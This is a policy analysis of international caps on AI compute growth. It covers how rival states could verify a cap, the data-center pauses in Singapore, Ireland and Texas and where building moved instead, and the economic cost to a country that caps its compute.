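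Anyone estimating a country's computing capacity from chip vendors' accounts also has to trace the chips to their users. Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The accounts could therefore show some new capacity before the chips are running, but outsiders see them only after the quarter ends.

Outside observers can estimate chip shipments fairly soon after they happen. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips shipped was up about 65 percent from the previous quarter, and their total computing power had doubled.

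Chinese analysts can read American company accounts, but American analysts get much less from Huawei, which isn't listed on any stock exchange. They can estimate China's legal imports from the accounts of Nvidia and AMD, but smuggled chips appear there as sales to some other country. Smuggling therefore distorts the national totals without changing the world total, which is a serious problem for a cap on one country.

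Chips made in China are harder still to count, because they may be missing from the world total as well. Epoch AI's count of sales includes Huawei but no other Chinese maker. Memory is again the most promising indicator to watch. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The United States could therefore estimate the most China could produce without inspecting Chinese factories. But 11 percent of Nvidia's output might still be more than a tight cap would allow China to add.

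### What a cooperative state could add

If a state wants its cap to convince others, it can give them information they can't collect from outside. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations.

The first step is for the state to declare its sites, with the number and type of chips at each, so that a rival only has to check the list instead of estimating everything from scratch. Inspectors don't need to visit every site. If 10 of 100 declared sites hold more chips than the state admits, inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 90 percent chance of visiting at least one of those 10.

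They would learn nothing that way about sites missing from the list. A rival would need challenge inspections to check those, in which it names a suspicious building and inspectors may enter at short notice. Six of the eight proposals include them. Challenge inspections work well with satellite imagery, because an analyst who sees an unexplained cooling tower could ask inspectors to look inside.

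Electricity meters would give continuous readings at little cost and immediately show if a site doubled its power use. But they wouldn't detect a state replacing old chips with more efficient ones, so the rival also needs to know which chips the site uses.

A registry would track each chip by serial number from the factory to its data center and record every later move. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could begin now by counting existing chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. This would require no new technology, but the government would have to agree to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable buildings.

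Chips could eventually report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show how far away it could be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A rival could then learn a chip's general location without entering the building. But the chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against this.

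Employees are another source of information. Scher and Thiergart expect employee interviews and whistleblower programs to work well, and both have precedents in earlier agreements. They would work best for detecting large projects, since a small hidden site employs few people who could reveal it.

If every new chip entered the registry, a rival would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think registering every new chip is technically possible. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the difficult part for a growth cap. The United States would have to trust a Chinese registry of Huawei's output or put its own inspectors in the factories.

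### Telling 30 percent from 45

A country with 10 million H100-equivalents promises to grow by no more than 30 percent a year but grows by 45 percent. The table shows its true stock at each growth rate, in millions, and the range a rival might report if the rival's estimates can be wrong by 10 percent either way.

| | Growth of 30% | Growth of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 13.0 (11.7 to 14.3) | 14.5 (13.1 to 16.0) |
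| After two years | 16.9 (15.2 to 18.6) | 21.0 (18.9 to 23.1) |
| After three years | 22.0 (19.8 to 24.2) | 30.5 (27.4 to 33.5) |

After one year the ranges overlap, so an estimate of 14 million H100-equivalents would fit either an honest state or a cheating one. After two years the ranges are only just separate, and by then the cheating state has about 4.1 million more than it promised, or two-fifths of its original stock.

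Larger errors would delay the discovery much further. If estimates can be wrong by a fraction e, the ranges separate after n years once

(1.45 / 1.30)ⁿ > (1 + e) / (1 − e).

A rival whose estimates have errors of 10 percent would need 1.8 years to tell that growth had slowed, and with errors of 20 percent it would need 3.7 years. With the factor-of-two ranges typical of Epoch AI's sales data, it would need more than six years, which is longer than most governments would wait for proof that a competitor was keeping to the cap.

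A rival can estimate growth more accurately if its errors stay the same from year to year. If a country's stock grows from 10 million chips to 14.5 million in a year, an analyst who always misses a tenth of them would count 9 million and then 13.05 million, which still shows the correct growth of 45 percent. Analysts should therefore keep their methods constant even when they suspect a steady undercount. But a cheating state would declare its permitted growth and hide only the excess, so the undercount would grow.

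In the first year the excess is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill 15 hidden sites of 100,000 each or 150 sites of 10,000. If a rival had a 5 percent chance of finding each of the 15 large sites, it would have a 54 percent chance of finding at least one. With 150 smaller sites and only a 1 percent chance of finding each, that would rise to 78 percent. The chances for each site are invented, and the calculation assumes that discoveries are independent. But the example shows that spreading hidden chips over more sites protects a state only if each smaller site is far harder to find.

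A country with less compute could more easily hide growth above the cap. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents and exceeded a 30 percent cap by the same 15 percentage points, it would have to hide 420,000 in the first year, which would fit in four or five large sites. Published estimates of China's current stock differ by far more than that, so without a declaration, nobody outside China could detect the excess from the total.

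### What a rival could check now

A limit on construction is the easiest promise to check. A state could promise to start building no more than a set number of megawatts of new sites each year, counting only sites above 50 megawatts, where satellite evidence is strong. A rival could monitor this without help and would see a breach while workers were still clearing the ground, usually more than a year before the chips ran.

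The rival should count new construction starts, because even if a state started no new sites, its existing projects would go on adding compute for a year or more. An analyst who watched only running data centers might wrongly conclude that the state had broken its promise.

Even with such a promise, outside observers would still be unsure how many chips the buildings hold and what kind they are. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that 76 percent of its racks are occupied, in line with a reported average for the surrounding district. If Huawei filled every rack, the campus would have about 107,000, and satellite images would show no new building. Newer chips in the same racks could raise the figure much further.

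China could roughly check an American cap on total compute, because large public companies own most of the chips and report what they spend. It would probably notice a doubling within a few months, but it probably couldn't tell whether compute had grown 45 percent in a year or 30 percent. The United States couldn't check a Chinese cap even that well unless Beijing declared how many chips it had and let someone count them.

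## What pauses on data-center building did in Singapore, Ireland and Texas

Singapore, Ireland and Texas have each stopped or restricted approvals for new data centers, but none did so to reassure a rival. Singapore was short of land and electricity and had climate commitments to meet. Ireland feared power cuts, and the governor of Texas was responding to complaints about the grid, water and electricity bills. These cases show how quickly building slows once a government wants it to and where companies go instead, but not whether a rival would believe a growth cap.

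### Singapore's pause and its fixed allotments

In the five years to early 2021, Singapore approved 14 data centers on industrial state land, with room for 768 megawatts of computing equipment, up from 12 with 307 megawatts in the previous five years. These figures come from *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), the Ministry of Trade and Industry's (MTI) answer to a parliamentary question. In response to the increase, the government stopped releasing state land for data centers and halted their development on existing state land. It told the industry in 2019, but in 2021 a member of parliament still had to ask whether a moratorium existed and when the government had announced it. The communications ministry, MCI (2024), later described a three-year pause to study how the industry could grow within Singapore's climate commitments.

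Singapore's data-center capacity kept growing in the meantime. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) put it at about 1,000 megawatts in 2021, and a government roadmap of May 2024 put it at more than 1,400. The government didn't choose the first builders after the pause until July 2023, so they can have added very little of the increase. Part of the increase may come from a different way of counting, but most of it probably came from projects approved before the pause. Over ten years Singapore had approved 1,075 megawatts on top of its existing data centers. Since only about 1,000 megawatts in total were available in 2021, companies were almost certainly still building some of the approved capacity.

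Singapore's pause ended in 2022, and companies now compete for a fixed number of megawatts of data-center capacity in each round. The Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority choose the winners.

| | Pilot round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Awarded | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Capacity | About 80 MW | 200 MW, in four equal shares |
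| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |
| Limit on total power per unit of computing power | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green energy | Applicants proposed their own plans | At least 50 percent |

The efficiency limit in the table applies to a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. At 1.25, cooling and other overheads add a quarter to the equipment's use. According to IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022), applicants also had to explain how they would improve Singapore's international connections and what else they would invest in. EDB's *Launch of second data centre* (2025) added AI to the goals and specified which green energy sources would count, including biomethane and low-carbon hydrogen.

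Singapore didn't completely fix the size of an allotment in advance. DCD's *Dissecting Singapore's pilot for green data centers* reports that officials first planned to divide 60 megawatts among sites of 10 to 30 megawatts each. They eventually awarded about 80, which EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) attributes to the quality of the proposals. Each round drew more than 20 proposals. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026) says the need for a third round will be reviewed in 18 to 24 months.

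Singapore's two rounds of approvals total 280 megawatts in the seven years since 2019, or 40 a year. It approved an average of about 154 megawatts a year in the five years to early 2021, and the pace just before the pause was probably higher because few of those approvals can have come after 2019. Singapore has therefore cut new approvals by roughly three-quarters.

Singapore still has no predetermined upper limit on its total data-center capacity, according to its digital development ministry (MDDI, 2026). A separate scheme is also open to companies that promise exceptional strategic or economic benefits, so the government may approve some capacity outside the competitive rounds.

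### The building boom in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had almost no data-center capacity in 2020 but about 80 percent of Malaysia's operating total in 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, an intergovernmental economic research office. More than half of Johor's data centers exceed 100 megawatts, each larger than Singapore's whole pilot round.

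The property consultancy Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* (2026) estimates Johor's data-center capacity at 872 megawatts in 2025 and forecasts 1,740 megawatts in 2027. Over the same two years, it forecasts that Singapore's capacity will grow only from 1,110 to 1,154 megawatts.

The market-data firm DC Byte (2024) attributes much of Johor's early growth to Singapore's pause and says the Indonesian island of Batam benefited too. Singapore's restrictions could have displaced roughly 800 megawatts of demand. If the country had continued to approve 154 megawatts a year, it would have approved about 1,075 in seven years, or 800 more than it did. Johor now has about 1,110 megawatts running, so it has gained more capacity than Singapore appears to have given up.

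Some of that growth would have come to Johor anyway, because of worldwide demand for AI and because Johor had more land to offer than Singapore. But the same companies work on both sides of the strait. ST Telemedia, which won 50 megawatts in Singapore in August, plans to build up to 166 in Johor, according to The Independent Singapore's *STT GDC secures US$1.37 billion green financing for Johor data centre campus*. Singapore's officials encouraged this. When EDB announced the pilot winners, it praised their plans to link Singapore with data centers abroad.

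Johor's planned capacity is far less certain. The Edge Malaysia's *Johor leads Asia-Pacific data centre pipeline* (2026) reports 8,542 megawatts of future projects, nearly eight times what is running. At the end of 2024, Malaysian data centers had electricity contracts for 5,900 megawatts but drew only 405, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). A government report quoted in CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027* found that they drew 710 megawatts in 2025. A rival who counted announcements would greatly overestimate how much building had moved to Johor, but Malaysian data centers' electricity use still rose by 75 percent in a year.

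Malaysia has begun to restrict building as well. Operators of the 19 data centers running in Johor requested 73 million litres of water a day and received approval for 21 million, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output*. In February 2026 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that the country had been limiting approvals for non-AI data centers for one or two years, while AI projects kept their priority. Singapore's second round also favoured advanced computing for AI. Both governments were short of electricity and gave AI projects a better chance of getting it, whereas a state trying to reassure a rival would do the opposite. A country's AI compute can therefore grow faster while its data-center growth slows.

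### Irish contracts from before the restriction

Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, tightened the rules for connecting data centers in November 2021. It told the grid companies to consider whether a site was in an area where the grid was already strained, whether the developer would bring its own generators or batteries, and whether the data center could use less power during shortages. The result was close to a ban around Dublin, where most Irish data centers are. EirGrid, which operates the national transmission grid, indicated that it didn't expect to offer new connections there until about 2028.

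Data centers' electricity use kept rising, as figures from Ireland's Central Statistics Office show.

| Year | Data centers' electricity use (terawatt-hours) | Increase in a year | Share of metered national use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.0 | | 14% |
| 2022 | 5.3 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 7.0 | 10% | 22% |

Data centers used 5 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2015. In the three years after the regulator's restriction, their consumption rose by about 75 percent, from four terawatt-hours a year (an average of about 460 megawatts) to seven (about 800 megawatts), because the regulator had left existing contracts alone. In 2021 data centers held contracts for roughly 1,800 megawatts, including the sites already running. Developers had applied for about 2,000 more, but all the growth could have fitted within contracts that companies signed before the restriction.

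Annual growth fell from 31 percent to 10 percent, as one would expect if companies were using up their old contracts. Ordinary commercial caution could have had the same effect, and the national figures don't distinguish between the two.

Knight Frank expects Dublin's capacity to grow by 12 percent between 2025 and 2027, from 1,266 to 1,421 megawatts. It expects capacity to grow by 35 percent in Frankfurt and 74 percent in London, and almost to double in Madrid. In 2022 the press reported that Amazon and Microsoft were considering these three cities for expansions they had planned for Dublin. Some demand probably moved from Dublin, but the forecasts don't show how much, because capacity in the other cities would have grown anyway.

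Other developers tried to stay in Ireland without a grid connection by applying to connect to the gas network so they could run their own generators. In July 2022 the government said that data centers powered this way would conflict with its climate policy.

Ireland's regulator replaced the 2021 rules in December 2025. A new data center must now provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that match the power it requests from the grid. It also has six years to start covering at least 80 percent of its yearly consumption with new renewable electricity from Ireland. These conditions on new connections replaced the earlier restriction. Ireland has never capped total megawatts, so growth could speed up again if enough developers can meet the conditions.

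### The Texas pause of 2026

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to stop approving new data-center connections until state officials had audited the projects applying for them. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that large customers had requested 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) puts the whole state's record peak demand, set in July, at 91 gigawatts. Developers will never build most of what they have requested, and one purpose of the audit was to identify the real projects.

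The pause covered every data center waiting for an ERCOT connection, whatever its size or purpose. ERCOT also postponed its first joint study of requests for 75 megawatts or more. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identifies two likely exceptions: about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area and sites that generate all their own power. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* immediately pointed out that developers could avoid the pause by installing gas generators.

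Seven weeks later, on 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). Gas generators usually need an air permit, so the second order probably affected many self-powered sites that the first had missed.

In October two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that some construction permits for data centers were still going through despite the second order. The regulator said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

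Texas officials learned a good deal about the projects. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that only 28 of 377 companies replied to an earlier state survey. This time Abbott threatened to deny a grid connection to any project that didn't cooperate, and ERCOT received answers for 93 percent of 465 projects. KEDT's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) describes more than 250 questions on subjects including ownership, finance and on-site power. ERCOT may publish totals but is keeping individual answers confidential.

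Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. Later that month his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished collecting information on the projects' effects on communities, and the regulator resumed processing permits. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data center. ERCOT had not yet published its findings, and the full report was due on 10 December.

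The environmental halt lasted about two months, and neither of Abbott's orders had set an end date. A rival could hardly treat such a pause as a lasting limit. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes stricter rules, but that promise depends on a single elected official. She takes office in January, which gives developers a strong reason to get permits before then.

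### How long building continues after a pause

Ireland provides the best evidence that committed projects keep adding growth during a pause, because its statistics office measured that growth for three years. Singapore's less exact figures suggest the same. It is too early to tell in Texas, because the pause lasted only months and a large site takes more than a year to build. Companies with approved grid connections could continue, although some that still needed environmental permits may have been delayed from September.

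A committed project can also be a data center that is already running but uses only part of the power in its contract. Epoch AI found that large AI sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity. By that rough guide, Ireland's 1,800 megawatts of contracts could support an average draw of 1,080 to 1,440 megawatts, between two and three times what data centers were using in 2021. A state that capped only new contracts could let its compute grow by at least that much, and further as its chips improved. Whoever negotiates the baseline should therefore ask how much contracted power each site isn't using, as well as which projects are unfinished.

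In Ireland, a rival who watched only running data centers would probably have seen no restraint for two or three years. A state that wants credit earlier has to publish its approvals, and its rival has to accept a drop in approvals as the first evidence of compliance.

### Moving abroad or off the grid

Singapore is the clearest case of building moving abroad. Ireland probably lost some projects to other European cities, but nobody has measured how many. In Texas, developers could turn to counties outside ERCOT or to other states, but the pause was too short to show whether many did.

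The United States and China could not move data-center construction abroad as easily as Singapore did. Johor is close enough to serve Singapore's customers with little delay, and it could add the equivalent of Singapore's entire capacity within a few years. No neighbour could absorb most of America's planned growth that quickly, and export controls on advanced chips would hinder a Chinese move. But even a small share of American growth would be large. If the United States held back 5 million H100-equivalents and companies installed a tenth of them in Canada or the Gulf, half a million would fall outside the cap, unless it also covered what American companies own or rent abroad.

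Developers in both Ireland and Texas took data centers off the grid or tried to. Singapore has little room for private power plants, and its pause covered land, so an off-grid data center on state land would still have needed approval. A government that wants to limit building through permits leaves developers fewer ways around the limit by controlling land, as Singapore did, than by restricting grid connections. Abbott's second order brought Texas closer to Singapore's approach, because a site without a grid connection still needed environmental permits.

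Ireland's new rules show that a restriction's purpose can change. The regulator wanted to protect the grid, so it was satisfied once developers supplied enough of their own power, which would do nothing for a rival worried about military AI.

### Public allotments and private refusals

Outsiders can check far more under Singapore's public award rounds than they could during its original pause. An analyst can list the eight awards, look for the buildings and ask why any other large site has appeared. However, officials announce the awards years before the chips run. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore’s limited data centre capacity could drive more demand to Johor* cites an estimate by the credit-rating agency Fitch that Singapore had only 25 megawatts under construction after the second round, although the two rounds had awarded 280.

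The awards alone don't show Singapore's total data-center capacity. Knight Frank counts about 1,118 megawatts, while The Straits Times gives an estimate of 1,600. To check a percentage cap, a rival would need to settle that difference and get a list of everything approved outside the award rounds.

Ireland never published allotments, and outsiders couldn't easily learn which developers the grid companies had turned away. But its yearly electricity figures showed how much power data centers used, which Singapore's awards didn't. Planning decisions provided some further details. In August 2024, for example, a Dublin-area council refused Google permission for a new data center, partly because the grid lacked capacity.

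In Texas the governor's orders were public, but the most useful information about individual projects was not. The campaign groups found permits that were still going through without seeing any of ERCOT's survey answers, and an analyst in Beijing could have found them in the same records. A state that publishes every permit, even if it never sets a fixed allotment, is therefore easier to check than one that announces a pause but keeps its decisions private.

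A government designing a growth cap could combine the Singaporean and Irish practices by publishing each site's allotment and the metered electricity use of all data centers every year. A rival could then see what the state had permitted and roughly how fast companies were using it.

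## Estimating the economic cost to the state that caps

A government that caps its AI compute gives up data centers that its companies would otherwise have built. The planned spending on those data centers is a poor measure of the country's loss, though it is easy to look up. At first it overstates the loss, because shortages would have stopped some of the projects and foreign chipmakers would have received much of the money. Later it can understate the loss, because it leaves out what the data centers would have earned.

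### From planned growth to lost capacity

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Project how much capacity companies would add each year without the cap.
2. Reduce the projection to what the supply of power, chips and credit would have allowed.
3. Subtract the growth that the cap permits.
4. Put a value on the remainder for each year the cap lasts.

Suppose companies could add 14 gigawatts next year, after allowing for shortages, and the cap permits 8. The country would then have 6 gigawatts less than it would have had without the cap. If the same figures apply every year, the gap will be 12 gigawatts after two years and 18 after three. The total loss over the three years is the sum of these gaps, 36 gigawatt-years, which is twice the result of tripling the first year's loss.

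The projection is usually based on company plans. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720 to $740 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald considers a trillion dollars likely in 2027, and a Bank of America forecast reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* goes as high as $1.163 trillion. These figures would mean growth of 37 to 59 percent from the midpoint of the 2026 range, although Bank of America may be counting more companies.

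When prices are rising, spending grows faster than the amount of equipment it buys. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. If prices rose at that rate for a year, 37 percent more spending would buy only about 21 percent more equipment.

Company totals also include spending unrelated to AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) report in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that servers and networking made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. To isolate AI spending in national statistics, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment and attributes everything above it to AI.

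An analyst also has to work out which projects would have been late even without the cap. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity it had arranged to use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028, and that buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer.

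### Why imported chips add little to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. Statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports, because the spending totals include goods made abroad. In ColoradoBiz, Hannah Rubinton of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis gives the example of an American store that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds about $500 to American GDP.

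The same subtraction applies to AI chips. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware. If all that hardware is imported, cancelling a one-gigawatt project would reduce investment by $44 billion and imports by $30 billion, so GDP would fall by only $14 billion. The actual loss would be somewhat larger because some of the hardware's value is American, including Nvidia's profit on chips made in Taiwan.

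Estimates of AI's part in American growth depend heavily on how analysts handle imports. Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve add up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers. They then subtract net computer imports, after reducing them to allow for goods that go to consumers. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their result for the first quarter of 2026. Knightley, of the bank ING, makes a similar correction in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* but also subtracts net semiconductor imports. The consultancy Capital Economics gives a rounder estimate in *AI now a key driver of growth*, without a detailed method.

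Two calculations give much lower figures. The first, by the analyst Joseph Politano and reported by Tom's Hardware, covers 2025. The chief economist of Goldman Sachs thought AI had added "basically zero" that year. The second, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), compares computer and software investment with imports of computers and semiconductors in the third quarter of 2026, leaving out data-center construction.

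| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politano, in Tom's Hardware | 2025 | Not given | 0.2 of 2.2 percentage points |
| Soto and colleagues, in Axios | First quarter of 2026 | About 1.2 of 2.1 points (implied) | 0.73 of 2.1 points |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Capital Economics | Year to mid-2026 | Not given | About a third of growth |
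| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Not given | About zero |

A third of recent growth is a reasonable estimate for the year to mid-2026, but the figure can change quickly. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), while AI imports roughly offset AI investment. Some of the imported chips may not have been installed yet, in which case they would have counted as imports but not yet as computer investment.

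All these figures measure contributions to growth, so they depend on whether AI investment is rising. If companies spent the same amount every year, the contribution would be zero, and a cap that reduced yearly building would make it negative.

The import correction also matters only while companies are building data centers. Once imported chips are running, the services they provide count as domestic production. A gigawatt of computing capacity rents for about $24 billion a year at current prices, more than the $14 billion its construction adds to GDP. Most of the loss from a cap therefore comes in later years, when the data centers it prevented would have been running.

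Capital Economics thinks AI accounted directly or indirectly for more than half of China's growth between the first and second quarters of 2026. That estimate covers a single quarter, so it isn't strictly comparable with the one-third figure for the United States. Capital Economics also distrusts China's official annual growth rate of 4.3 percent, and its own measure of activity showed growth of about 3.2 percent in May. Still, a Chinese cap would probably reduce GDP by more for each dollar of cancelled spending than an American one would, because Chinese factories make a large and growing share of the country's chips.

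### Sales, users, taxes and share prices

AI companies would lose the sales that the missing capacity could have supported. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that roughly $17 billion of this came in the third quarter, and that compute and infrastructure expenses for the nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent. These figures imply that Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure and had about $1.77 in revenue for each dollar spent.

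Another dollar of compute wouldn't necessarily bring in another $1.77, since some customers would accept a smaller model or slower answers. Lost sales also differ from lost profit, and Anthropic's operating margin was minus 3 percent in its latest quarter. Adding a laboratory's sales to what it pays for rented chips would count the same money twice, because it pays for the chips out of its sales.

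Some of those sales would go to foreign suppliers. The Brussels Times reports that American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, has fallen from about 70 percent to about 30 percent in a year. However, OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for GPT-5.5, while DeepSeek charges $0.14 for V4 Flash. If every American model cost $5 and every other model $0.14, American companies would still collect about 94 percent of the money. An American cap would tend to raise American prices further, giving more customers a reason to switch. Those who rebuilt their software around a foreign model might not return when the cap ended.

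The loss to users is the hardest to value. Soto and colleagues note that experiments consistently find productivity gains from AI tools. They cite one by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. But if a firm's staff spend a fifth of their time on such a task, the assistant saves less than 3 percent of their total time. Soto and colleagues also find that productivity trends across whole industries have stayed fairly steady, even where workers are most exposed to AI. A cap would leave existing tools running, so users would lose only the extra use and better models that new capacity would have made possible.

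Governments would lose less tax revenue under a cap than the size of the industry suggests, because many American states already give up some of it through incentives. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value typical state incentives at $338 million over the life of a 100-megawatt site, or about $3.4 billion per gigawatt. If a cap prevents a site from being built, the state can't count that money as lost revenue.

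Share prices could fall as soon as a government announced a cap, and households would then spend less. Knightley assumes that Americans spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. On that assumption, a $5 trillion fall in household wealth would reduce consumption by $75 billion, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. The effect may be stronger. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites research by Bigot and Espic, who attribute half of the 2 percent growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth. Adding the fall in share prices to the companies' lost profits would count the same loss twice, because shares would fall when investors expected those profits to disappear.

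### One gigawatt delayed by a year

Published estimates of the cost of building a gigawatt of AI data centers range from $35 billion to $60 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) attributes the low figure to the research firm Bernstein and reports Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, has since put the cost at up to $47 billion with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips.

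The estimates differ mostly in the cost of computing hardware. Excluding hardware, Bernstein's breakdown puts the building, power and cooling at about $15 billion, and Epoch AI's puts them at $14 billion. Applying Epoch's proportions to Nvidia's highest figure gives $19 billion. If all the hardware is imported, postponing a gigawatt therefore reduces domestic spending by $14 to $19 billion in the year it was due.

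The delay also postpones revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, or about $24 billion a year for a gigawatt. The owner of a site that opens a year late doesn't lose all of that, because most of the revenue comes a year later, as do the bills for chips, power and staff. In their model, the delay costs the owner about 5.5 percent of the site's value. The table scales their results up to a gigawatt.

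| Case | What the cap does | Sales affected | Owner's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Adds three months to a project that shortages had already delayed | $6 billion postponed | About $1.8 billion |
| Central | Moves the whole project back a year | $24 billion postponed | About $5.5 billion |
| High | Leaves installed chips idle for a year without extending their working life | $24 billion lost | About $23 billion |

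The high case subtracts only the cost of the electricity that idle chips wouldn't use, which Foxconn estimates at about $1.3 billion a year. Forcing companies to leave delivered chips unused costs about four times as much as postponing a new site, which is another reason to include those chips in the baseline.

The central figure is sensitive to rental prices. In the same model, a 5 percent rise in revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5 percent. If rents were 20 percent lower, the value would fall by about a third and a year's delay would cost roughly $3.6 billion. Under a cap in megawatts, an owner who waited could fill the site with better chips, which would offset part of the loss. Europe 2031 estimates that a gigawatt in China provides only about 40 percent as much compute. At the same price per unit of compute, it would earn about $10 billion a year.

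The central estimate for the country that fell 6 gigawatts behind each year is a loss of $33 billion in the first year and $99 billion in the third, or about 0.1 and 0.3 percent of GDP in an economy the size of America's. The estimate leaves out users' losses and the government's lost tax revenue, and it assumes that companies eventually build every postponed site. For each gigawatt they never build, they lose the whole value of the site, around $100 billion.

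### Wenger's case for slowing down together

The venture capitalist Albert Wenger argues in Continuations that every AI company would be better off if they all agreed to slow down. He thinks businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so AI companies are spending more and more for shrinking returns. They keep building because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

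Suppose two companies compete for $100 billion in sales, and each spends $40 billion on data centers. If they split the sales evenly, each keeps $10 billion after that spending. If both cut their spending to $20 billion, they still split the sales evenly, but each keeps $30 billion. If only one cuts and its sales fall to $20 billion, it keeps nothing while its competitor keeps $40 billion. Neither company would therefore cut its spending alone, but both would gain from an agreement to cut together.

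Companies' accounts offer some support for this view. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they took in during the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. After the results, the biggest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value, so some investors might welcome a limit on spending. Wenger expects a slowdown to set off a stock-market correction, but he prefers one now to a worse one after companies have borrowed more.

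Slower building would also relieve power grids and free workers and equipment for other uses. Baker says businesses in parts of the United States can't find construction workers, and he thinks AI is crowding out other investment. If so, other projects would make up some of the lost activity. But *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a Pantheon analyst who was worried by how widespread the decline in other equipment spending had become. If companies are cutting back because their own customers are buying less, a cap would remove the one kind of investment that is still growing.

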